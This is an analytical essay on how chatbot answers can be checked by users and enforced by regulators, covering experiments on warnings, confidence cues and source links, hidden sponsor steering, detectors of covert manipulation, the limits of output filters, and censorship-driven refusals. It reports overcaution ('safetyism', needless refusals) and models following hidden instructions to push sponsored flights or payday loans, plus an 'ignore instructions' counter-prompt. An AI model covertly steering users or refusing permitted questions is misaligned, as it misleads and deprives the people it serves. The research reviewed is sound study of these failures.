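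AI summaries could eventually make chatbots' answers worse if they reduce the income of reliable sources, because the next generation of models may then have fewer of those sources to draw on. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when reliable sources are scarce and questionable ones are plentiful. Some evidence supports each step, but nobody has shown that the whole process is happening. So far, AI Overviews have become more accurate while publishers have lost visitors.

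Governments can affect these sources too. A study in *Nature*, also described by NPR, found that models gave more favourable answers about China's government and leaders in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom and attributed it to state control of the media, which shapes the text that models learn from. Testing only in English would not have revealed this slant, and a person who reads only Chinese has no easy way to discover it.

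To find out whether public knowledge is getting worse, researchers would have to ask large groups of people the same factual questions for years and compare those who rely on chatbots with similar people who do not. Google introduced AI Overviews gradually, expanding from seven countries in 2024 to 229 countries and territories by 2025. This offered a chance to compare places with and without them. Researchers used such methods to study clicks and page views, which websites record automatically. Nobody seems to have kept comparable records of what people knew before the summaries arrived, and it is too late to do so now.

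## Whether users can check answers when they are given help

A wrong answer does less harm if the user notices the error before acting on it. Disclosure rules and the argument that competition will reward better chatbots both depend on users noticing errors. Researchers have therefore tested several kinds of help, including warnings, links and better ways of asking questions, mostly in online experiments with a few hundred people.

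*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline, because the participants who used a chatbot had no help in judging its answers. The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems, such as a headache caused by bleeding around the brain. Participants had to choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had in mind. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

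The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full descriptions, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so if a third of the chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did. The models chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time on their own, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the control group.

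The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete. Users also often failed to pick the right suggestion. Only 34% of the conditions that the chatbots suggested were correct, and only slightly more of those on users' final lists were, at 38.7%. Two users described the brain bleed in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

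The participants only imagined their symptoms, and current chatbots may do better than the 2024 models tested. The gap still matters to regulators because ordinary tests did not predict it. The models did well on medical exam questions, and another model playing the patient named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. A regulator who wants to know whether a health chatbot helps the public would have to test it with members of the public.

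### General warnings

The simplest help is a standing notice that answers may be wrong, like the ones companies promised the Italian competition authority. The best evidence for such notices comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), a study of 400 Americans. Participants answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. On the logic questions, the advice was wrong about half the time. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify the information.

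When advice on the logic questions differed from their first answer, participants who saw no reminder adopted 66% of the right advice and rejected 44% of the wrong advice. With the reminder, these figures rose to 71% and 56%. The combined improvement was statistically significant, but the reminder had no such effect on the jar estimates. It also did not significantly raise final scores on either task. Participants saw the reminder only four times, so they had little chance to get used to it. They were also told not to look anything up, so the reminder could only make them think harder.

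Other experiments have found little or no effect. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, which had about 600 participants, a disclaimer did not significantly change people's trust in AI-generated information. A message discrediting AI as a source in advance did lower trust, but trusting every answer less does not necessarily help people spot the wrong ones.

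*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) tested warnings on 669 people who had AI write a paragraph expressing their views. The writers had to acknowledge a pop-up before editing the paragraph and again before choosing between their own version and the AI's. Some warnings were specific, such as that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. Without a warning, writers edited 23.1% of the AI's paragraphs and preferred the AI's version 57.8% of the time. None of the warnings reliably changed either figure. The writers needed no expertise to check these paragraphs because they knew their own opinions, but some may have noticed how the AI changed those opinions and liked the result.

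Surveys that ask people how warnings affect them are less reliable. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate from 1 to 5 how much a disclaimer had influenced their opinion of a short text. The average was 3.40 for texts with a disclaimer in bold type and 3.12 for texts with no disclaimer, so people apparently reported being influenced by a disclaimer that was not there.

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people to judge 15 chatbot answers about health problems. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion, but the study did not vary them independently of the answers' other features. The researchers judged five of the answers to be wrong, and the share of participants who agreed that each of these was accurate ranged from 11% to 36%. People can therefore recognise some bad medical advice without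 help, at least when a survey asks them about accuracy on every page.

TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) covers a June 2026 research review that also describes warning labels as a potentially weak safeguard. EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* reports that chatbots have been giving fewer medical disclaimers. On this evidence, users probably lose little from having fewer disclaimers.

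### Highlighting doubtful words

A more selective warning marks only the doubtful parts of an answer, such as words the model gave a low probability. Bo and colleagues did this for a second group, marking the least probable words in red and borderline ones in pink. A third group received advice that argued for an answer without stating it, so they had to work it out themselves.

The table shows the results for the logic questions. The last two columns are calculated from the first two and show how often people would have made the right decision if half or a tenth of the disputed advice had been wrong.

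| Help | Adopted right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Right decisions if half is wrong | Right decisions if a tenth is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 44% | 55% | 64% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 64% | 70% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 62% | 57% | 53% |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 63% | 61% | 59% |

Highlighting led people to reject more of the wrong advice, but they also seem to have rejected more of the right advice. This is worthwhile if a chatbot is often wrong but harmful if it is usually right. The last column is only an illustration, because the drop from 66% to 52% could be due to chance, but it suggests that help which merely makes people more suspicious will become less useful as chatbots improve. The accuracy paradox describes the opposite danger, that people become too trusting.

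Highlighting improbable words can also flag unusual phrasing instead of doubtful facts, and Bo and colleagues did not tell participants how they had chosen the words. People who saw the highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than the group without any help did, so a provider that competes for users would have little reason to add highlighting.

### Stated confidence

A chatbot could also show users its confidence in an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much useful information users currently miss. They showed 301 people models' answers to academic multiple-choice and trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which users normally cannot see.

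For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. People reading the usual explanations rated the right answer higher only 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. They also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

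This gap matters for the earlier example, in which an answer was worth checking only if its chance of being wrong was above 20%. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong, a warning may mark at most 10% of the right answers, and confidence follows one bell curve for right answers and another for wrong ones. A warning based on the models' internal confidence would then catch about 40% of the wrong answers, and 31% of the answers it marked would be wrong. Users who relied on their own doubts would catch about 18% of the wrong answers, and only 17% of the answers they doubted would be wrong, too few to justify checking.

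The researchers then tested whether wording could convey the models' confidence. They had the models begin with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am somewhat sure", and readers adjusted their ratings accordingly. When the researchers selected cases where the wording matched the model's actual confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The multiple-choice participants also had to answer the questions themselves, and their answers did not improve. They mostly lacked the knowledge to find a better answer. When they chose a different answer from the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

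Telling users that an answer is uncertain may help more when they can look elsewhere. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people answered medical questions with a chatbot and could also check other sources. Phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" in the chatbot's answers made participants more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Even so, people with the chatbot did worse overall than people without one. Someone who is unsure about a paracetamol dose can read the packet or ask a pharmacist, so a chatbot's statement of its confidence is most useful where a second source is easy to reach.

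### Source links

Many chatbots already link to their sources, but few people follow the links. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analyses the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025. People clicked on a link inside an AI summary in only 1% of visits to results pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

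The comparison is not randomised, and Google shows summaries more often for questions, which may need fewer clicks anyway. But the drop from 15% to 8% is a 47% fall, not far from the 38% fall in the randomised field experiment mentioned earlier, so the summaries probably cause much of it. Losing some of these clicks does no harm, since someone who wants a film's release date has little reason to check it.

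Yazan and colleagues gave people a stronger reason to check. They asked 199 people six factual questions, such as which non-primate animal was the first to recognise itself in a mirror, and paid a small bonus for accuracy. A chatbot displayed a wrong answer to three of the questions, with links to sources, and a button below the answer opened a web search. A browser extension recorded the pages participants visited.

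Of the 199 people, 82 opened at least one ordinary web page for every question and 63 never opened one. People who trusted chatbots more opened fewer pages. Whether the chatbot's answer was right made no measurable difference to whether people checked it, so checking was mostly a personal habit. Only 1% of the ordinary pages people opened came from links the chatbot had supplied.

Participants who visited more ordinary web pages did not give better answers, partly because the researchers had chosen questions on which search results are also misleading. Those who consulted another AI source were more accurate overall, but the benefit was clear only when the first chatbot had been right. Participants knew that the extension was recording them, so ordinary users may check even less.

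Checking an answer online can leave users more misled if unreliable pages dominate the search results. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching the web to evaluate news articles made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true.

Better design might encourage more checking. Yu et al. (2026) showed Chinese adults aged 60 and over screenshots of a chatbot, with a set of safety cues, including source labels, added for a randomly chosen group. People who saw the cues were more likely to say they would verify the answer. The study cannot show which cue was responsible. It also measured only the intention to check, which is weaker evidence than the browsing records, in which hardly anyone opened the links.

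### Learning how to question a chatbot

Users can also change how they ask. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on hidden steering, building on an experiment by Wu and colleagues. They told a travel assistant, in a hidden instruction, that its site had a sponsorship agreement with certain airlines. The assistant then had to advise on two similar flights, a sponsored one costing $1,200 to $1,500 and another costing $500 to $700. The researchers ran 100 trials on each of twelve models, ten of them open-weight and two from OpenAI.

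They then added one of four short requests to the user's message. The table shows how often the models recommended the sponsored flight.

| What the user added | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
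| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The last request, for a table, nearly eliminated the bias, although one small model still recommended the sponsored flight in 8% of trials. It also worked better than changing the hidden instructions. Telling GPT-4o there to act only in the customer's interest reduced its rate of recommending the sponsored flight from 45% to 26%, while the table request reduced it to zero.

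However, the request also includes an instruction to choose by price, and this rule alone removes most of the bias, as shown in the fourth row. Such a rule would be harder to write for two equally good painkillers, or for a pension fund whose future return nobody knows. The assistant was also given both flights. If a deployer left the cheaper one off the list, even a neutral table would not reveal the omission.

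A second test involved a harmful product, payday loans, which are small and expensive. The user described financial distress, and a hidden instruction told the model to promote payday lenders. The OpenAI models promoted them in all 200 trials and the open-weight models in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues argue that a comparison would not protect this user, who is in no position to shop around. They tested the table request only on flights, so its effect here is unknown. A table that compared only payday lenders would leave out the option of not borrowing.

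Adding a caution to the prompt can also reduce a chatbot's errors. HIT Consultant (2025) describes a test at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, in which researchers planted invented medical details in questions to a chatbot. The chatbot often elaborated on the false details, but a one-line caution in the prompt cut these errors nearly in half. Most warnings addressed to people have had a smaller effect. Providers could put such a line in their chatbots' hidden instructions, so that users would not have to know to add it.

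### Whether ordinary users would think to ask

The sponsorship experiment involved no human users, so it shows what a good request can achieve but not how many people would make one. If one user in ten asked the open-weight models for the table, the average rate of sponsored recommendations would fall only from 46.9% to about 42%. Users also have to ask before they accept the recommendation, which may give them no reason to ask. When a customer had already chosen the unsponsored airline, GPT-4o still brought up the sponsored one in 79% of trials, and in 71% of those it did not clearly disclose the sponsorship.

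The experiments with real people are not encouraging. Most participants in Yazan and colleagues' study sent the chatbot no messages and used only the answer it displayed at the start. Several people in the medical study by Bean and colleagues asked mainly closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed the answers they could receive. One participant relied on the AI's apparent confidence. Another seems to have deliberately held back information and later used it to test the chatbot's suggestions.

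Maier and colleagues recommend teaching people to ask for comparisons, which they think would cost far less than retraining every commercial chatbot. The evidence that teaching would work is indirect. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, when the chatbot was wrong, people's odds of answering correctly were about 50% higher for each standard deviation of knowledge about chatbots (roughly the difference between an average person and one in the top sixth). But people who know more about chatbots may differ in other ways that explain this result. To test teaching properly, researchers would train a random half of the participants and check some weeks later whether they caught more errors than the other half. No such test seems to have been published.

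Research for British regulators suggests what users look for instead. DRCF's *New report on consumer use and understanding of generative AI* (2024), which covers financial and debt advice, found that few consumers understand in depth how the technology works. Consumers tend to use "signifiers" as shortcuts to decide how far to trust it. A regulator's approval could be one such shortcut, but so could a polished design. Approval would protect people only if the regulator had tested the answers; otherwise it could make them trust a bad chatbot more.

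Research for the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, found that people use AI for money matters mainly to summarise, explain, simplify and compare, so asking for a table would be a small step for many of them. It also found more use in complex areas such as investing, debt management and tax planning, where users are least able to judge the result. People were less willing to use AI as it became more autonomous, and they preferred safeguards, human oversight and accountability, so they seem to want somebody else to do part of the checking.

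### Faults that a single answer does not show

Helping users check answers is most promising against model error, because a model's internal state often gives some sign that it is guessing. A confidence statement could have prompted the woman with the pension to check with her old scheme before she relied on an invented payment rule. It would not reveal an omission, because high confidence in each sentence can be justified even when the answer leaves something out. The paracetamol answer would have passed a user's checks because its arithmetic was correct and a link to the daily limit would have supported it.

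A user who does not know which facts to mention could ask the chatbot what other information it needs. Of the 16 people in the medical transcripts whose first message was incomplete, seven added symptoms later, some because the chatbot asked, and nine never did. Providers could also easily build this kind of prompt into the chatbot.

Flattery is harder for users to resist. They can leave out their own opinion or ask for the case against it, and the models in Pradhan and colleagues' experiment could produce arguments for either side when asked. But people who like an answer have little reason to do either. Yazan and colleagues randomly gave some participants a chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high as with a neutral chatbot, though the estimate is imprecise (95% interval about 1.1 to 3.9 times).

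False claims that fraudsters plant online can defeat several kinds of help at once. A model may assign high confidence to a claim that appears on many pages, and its link may lead to the fraudster's own site. Users who search further may find more copies of the claim. Users who already know which sources to trust, such as the tax authority, can still catch the false claim.

Users can detect hidden steering only when they can see all the options and compare them on something measurable, such as price. They cannot tell from a single answer that a chatbot slightly favors a sponsor's equally good painkiller, or that it gives other people different advice. In 1,200 further trials, Maier and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 information about the customer's wealth. It recommended the expensive sponsored flight to customers with $500 in 10% to 15% of cases, and to customers with $200,000 in about 90%. A wealthy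 customer would have seen a plausible recommendation for a flight they could afford, and nothing in it would have shown that the model usually recommended the cheaper flight to poorer customers.

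## Whether enforcement would improve answers or suppress them

Users miss many of these faults, so a binding rule needs a court or an agency that can tell a bad answer from a good one. The rule also has to make providers correct their answers rather than stop answering, which may be cheaper. A government with the power to judge answers may also favour the ones that suit it.

### Facts, expert judgement and values

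A single conversation can call for several standards. If the woman with the pension asks how much tax she will owe on the £45,000, the answer is a settled fact. If she asks whether to use the money to clear her mortgage, the answer depends on expert judgement, and two competent advisers might disagree. If she asks whether the state should tax pensions this way, the answer depends on values.

A regulator can check a chatbot's reply about settled facts against a reference answer, which a tester writes from official sources before seeing the reply. The researchers who tested voting questions in ten American states used this method. The Munich court did something similar when it compared Google's summary with the linked pages. Reference answers need a date, because tax rates and voting deadlines change. They also need to list what a good answer includes, or testers will miss omissions.

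When answers depend on expert judgement, a panel of professionals can grade them without knowing which chatbot wrote them. An answer should not fail merely because a panel member would have advised something else. Since 1957 English courts have asked whether a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what a doctor did, and since 1997 they have also required that opinion to be logically defensible. A similar test would allow a chatbot to recommend either of two respectable courses of action. Disagreement among professionals limits how precisely a panel can judge. If advisers reject 5% of each other's answers, a chatbot with a rejection rate of 6% is hardly worse than they are.

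No reference answer or panel can settle a question of values, but a tester can still compare a chatbot's replies to opposite requests, such as requests for the best case for more immigration and for less. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude scored 94% on the company's own evaluation of political even-handedness. Such scores have limits, because a chatbot can be perfectly consistent by refusing both requests or by arguing both sides badly. Equal treatment is also the wrong goal where the facts favour one side, as they do on whether vaccines cause autism.

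The other standard for questions of values is disclosure, and checking it requires examining documents as well as the chatbot's answers. In *Auditing Large Language Models*, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) distinguish audits of the company, of the model before release, and of the applications that use it. An audit of the company could uncover a hidden instruction or a sponsorship contract even if no tester had noticed its effect.

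Choosing the standard for judging answers gives a regulator considerable power. If it treats a settled fact as a matter of opinion, chatbots can present a false claim as one of two reasonable views. It could also make an opinion official by treating it as settled, and people may then find that opinion hard to challenge. Regulators could reduce these risks by penalising wrong answers only where an accepted reference or professional standard already exists.

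### Ten kinds of hidden steering

Detecting an undisclosed aim from answers alone is much harder than checking a fact. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested how well software can detect "hidden intentions", their term for covert patterns in a model's output that push users towards some goal, whether somebody planned them or they arose in training.

They describe ten categories. Four concern how a chatbot wins trust: claiming expertise it lacks, inventing a consensus, playing on emotions and mirroring the user's beliefs. Three more are commercial manipulation, political manipulation, and false or biased information stated with confidence. The last three are unsafe computer code, vagueness that avoids any checkable claim, and "safetyism", which means needless refusals and moralising. A provider that feared penalties for wrong answers might resort to vagueness and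 needless refusals.

To test whether these patterns occur in real chatbots, the researchers wrote five prompts for each category that were likely to elicit it and gave them to three models. Every model produced at least one example. This shows that the patterns exist but not how common they are, and some examples are weak. When asked whether to recommend Chevrolet or Dongfeng cars, a very small DeepSeek model wrote "Cheapskate Chevrolet". The researchers count this as commercial manipulation, but it could be an error.

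The main test required answers known to be steered, so the researchers set up two small models to express a hidden intention when a certain topic came up and to answer normally otherwise. With 400 prompts for each category, they collected 4,000 answers, half of them steered. Simple classifiers, which are programs that sort text by learned patterns, often failed when the steering appeared in a new context. Larger language models were better judges, especially if the researchers told them which category to look for. The table shows their average error rates.

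| Judge | False alarms, category known | Steered answers missed, category known | False alarms, category unknown | Steered answers missed, category unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 12% | 19% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 18% | 10% | 27% |
| o3 | 10% | 22% | 3% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15% | 7% | 66% | 2% |

An auditor often does not know what kind of steering to expect, so the last two columns better represent a general search. Giving GPT-4.1 all ten definitions at once reduced the share it missed from 20% to 9% but raised its false alarms from 19% to 29%. Better models exist by late 2026 and may make fewer mistakes, although GPT-5.4, the newest judge in the test, mostly traded one kind of error for the other. The steering in the test was blatant and confined to single replies, so real steering would probably be harder to detect.

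### Why most alarms would be false

Even a much better detector would raise mostly false alarms if steering is rare. Suppose that 1 answer in 1,000 is steered, and that a detector catches 90% of the steered answers and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. Out of 100,000 answers, 100 are steered, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest answers. The share of flags that are right is

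$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 8\%.$$

About eleven in twelve flags are therefore on honest answers. At the error rates GPT-4.1 had when it knew the category, fewer than 1% of flags would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the better detector's false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%.

A regulator that fined providers for every flagged answer would mostly be fining them for honest answers. Providers would have a reason to avoid any wording that set off the detector, whether or not it misled anyone. The detector would still be useful for deciding which answers experts should read. At 15 minutes each, experts could read the 1,089 flagged answers in about 270 hours and find up to 90 steered ones, whereas reading all 100,000 answers would take 25,000 hours.

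The regulator can also choose which answers to test, with help from complaints and former employees. If it suspects a hidden commission and asks only for investment recommendations, perhaps 1 answer in 10 is steered. Of the answers the same detector flags, about 91% would then actually be steered. In some cases, a few hundred recommendations can show that a chatbot favours a sponsor's brand without the regulator having to judge any single answer.

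Srivastav and colleagues conclude that bans on manipulative AI, such as the EU's, will remain difficult to enforce without new auditing methods. Their results support this for inspectors who search broadly through ordinary conversations. The results are less relevant to inspectors who can read the provider's contracts and hidden instructions, a situation the experiment did not test.

### What a proof about perfect filters implies

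A legislature might try to avoid these problems by requiring providers to filter out every forbidden answer. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) proves when a perfect filter can exist. In the paper, a "guard" is a program that reads each output and either blocks or passes it, and a "policy" is the set of forbidden outputs. A perfect guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one.

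For a model that can produce any finite text, a perfect guard exists only if an algorithm can decide the policy. Such an algorithm must take any text, always finish, and correctly report whether the policy forbids that text.

An algorithm that can decide whether any text is forbidden under a policy can serve as a perfect guard for that policy. A perfect guard would also provide such an algorithm, because anyone could find out whether a text was forbidden by checking whether the guard blocked it. So if no algorithm can decide a policy, no perfect guard for it can exist.

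An algorithm can easily check whether a text complies with a policy that bans a list of phrases, but no algorithm can do this for every text when the policy forbids all false statements about whole-number arithmetic and permits all true ones. This result goes back to Kurt Gödel's work in the 1930s. The same is true of a policy that forbids exactly those computer programs that would do something harmful when run. Under such policies, any algorithm used as a guard misjudges infinitely many texts, and one that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

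Filters may still work well in practice. The infinitely many mistakes may all concern texts that hardly anyone would produce, and the proof sets no minimum for the average error rate. Real chatbots also have a maximum answer length, so the number of possible answers is finite and a perfect filter exists in principle, although nobody may know how to build it. Drug doses also remain decidable, since a program can look them up in a finite table. In medicine and politics, the main obstacles for regulators are missing knowledge and disagreement, which the proof does not cover.

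The proof is a reason to reject a law that forbids chatbots ever to output a falsehood on any subject, and to doubt a provider that promises they never will. Amer and colleagues recommend that a rule specify which errors it allows, at what rate, under what conditions of use and against what kind of attacker, and who reviews the mistakes. For example, a medicines regulator might require that fewer than 1% of answers about paracetamol doses be wrong. If a random sample of 300 answers contained no mistakes, the regulator could be about 95% confident that the chatbot met this standard. A provider could not use the proof as an excuse for failing to meet it.

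Perfect control is possible over actions that software can observe and stop. For example, a program could hold every payment a chatbot tries to make until the user confirms it, without judging the text that led to the payment. This would stop a chatbot from transferring a pension without permission, but not protect a user who confirms the transfer because of bad advice.

### Whether providers correct their answers or withhold them

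A filter that blocks too much can also do harm. Amer and colleagues point out that a blocked answer might have contained a warning or a remedy that somebody needed. Whether providers have reason to block too much depends on what a rule penalises.

Suppose a right answer is worth £5 to the user and a wrong one costs them £50. The user gains on average if the chance of an error is below about 9%. The provider earns 1p for each answer and, because victims trace few errors, pays an average of £1 for each wrong one. It profits from answering only if the chance of an error is below 1%, so it will refuse questions with error rates between 1% and 9%, even though users would be better off on average with an answer. If each of these refusals cost the provider about 8p, for instance because users left for a competitor, it would profit from answering whenever users gain on average.

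The clearest evidence that government pressure leads to refusals comes from China, where the pressure is political. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, asking each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 3% of the time.

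Some Chinese models also gave false or evasive answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% of the American models' answers. But two of the older Chinese models did about as well as the American models.

The gap in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology cannot explain the whole gap. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one released before China's 2023 rules took effect. This fits the view that the rules caused refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and Pan and Xu caution that their study does not establish cause. The study is also a poor guide to what an accuracy rule would do, because the Chinese rules penalise true statements that the government dislikes.

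Evidence from other countries consists mostly of single cases. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely said that he had been convicted in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT stopped responding whenever it was about to write his name, apparently because of a filter. This protected Hood, but it also kept users from learning true things about him or anyone else with that name. In January 2026 Google removed AI Overviews for some searches about liver blood tests after *The Guardian* reported that they were misleading. People who made those searches still got ordinary results, so they may have lost little.

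There is some evidence that pressure can also reduce errors. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers after the test that NPR reported. But providers also improve their models for commercial reasons, and nobody seems to have measured how much a legal penalty adds. When OpenAI compared two of its models, the one that declined far more questions still gave almost as many right answers, which suggests that more caution need not deprive users of many right answers. However, no law was involved, and the questions were hard. On easier questions, extra refusals would replace more right answers.

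A regulator can discourage needless refusals by measuring them alongside errors. A Chinese technical standard in force since November 2025 does this on paper. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) requires at least 90% of sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed risks. It also requires providers to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously seek illegal or "unhealthy" information, and to answer all others. This duty to answer may do little to get political questions answered, because Chinese law bans so much political content, but a medicines regulator elsewhere could copy the principle.

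People would have to judge the borderline cases. When half of the answers in the experiment by Srivastav and colleagues showed safetyism, 82% of GPT-4.1's flags for it were right. If only 5% had shown it, the share would have fallen to about 19%, by the same calculation as before. A regulator could avoid much of this problem by testing a chatbot on questions that professionals have already agreed it should answer, and counting its refusals.

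### Political control over standards of truth

Even a standard that sounds neutral can serve the government that writes it. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes its wording. Models must be truthful about facts and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be neutral tools that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in political judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

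Much of the order fits the standards described above, since it calls for accuracy on facts and disclosure on values. But its example is a problem because it names a dogma associated with the left and none associated with the right, which gives officials who enforce the order a hint about which answers to look for. The FTC's proposed statement on hidden steering has a similar slant.

The White House budget office's instructions to agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), leave out the example. Agencies must ask sellers for basic documents about the model and a way for users to report violations. They may also ask for the model's hidden instructions, changes made to comply with foreign rules, and the results of bias tests, such as comparisons of replies to paired political prompts. A seller that refuses to correct a violation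 can lose its contract. The instructions expire after two years unless the office extends them.

In early 2026, a draft from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, went further. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) restored the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion and left out the exception for judgements that users could see. It would have prevented models from refusing government requests because of the seller's own policies, and would have let the government keep its test questions and methods secret.

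After two rounds of public comments, GSA dropped most of the language about bias and ideology. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity. But the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and may suspend a model at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and overrides any conflicting seller terms, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A day later, the Pentagon issued contract templates that still refer to the order's two principles.

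Critics consider the final clause better but still open to abuse. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objects that "ideological content" can mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology says an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor", although the shorter text leaves less room for this.

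These rules apply only to what the government buys, so companies can still offer the public a different chatbot. But a company that wants to maintain only one model might change it for everyone to suit a large customer. Nobody seems to have shown that this has happened.

In China, chatbot providers whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch, and 238 services registered in 2024, Pan and Xu report. The regulator also audits how models answer politically sensitive questions. The government that enforces the rule meant to make answers more accurate therefore also censors criticism of itself.

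The *Nature* study of answers about China's government suggested that state influence can reach foreign models without any such rule. Fortune reports that several Claude and GPT models in the study could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media at rates of 3% to nearly 10%. A tester who used the most common view in Chinese-language text as the reference answer might therefore be grading chatbots against state media.

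Several safeguards could make political control harder. Regulators could rely on references that others wrote for another purpose, such as drug labels, so that nobody can tailor the reference answers to catch a particular chatbot. They could publish their grading criteria in terms that, as McSherry asks, contractors and an educated public can understand. They could keep each set of test questions secret until they have used it, so that providers cannot train their models on it, and then publish it. Outsiders could then check whether the regulators had tested both political sides equally.

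An expiry date like the one in the American instructions also helps, but it would protect more if the legislature decided on renewal instead of the office that issued the rules. Amer and colleagues want governments and companies that propose a restriction to explain exactly what it guarantees, what its downsides might be, and who can challenge and repair it. They would let people contest refusals as well as answers. A provider that loses a contract or pays a fine should be able to challenge the grading in court. These safeguards depend on courts and a press that can act against the government, so they would offer little protection in China.
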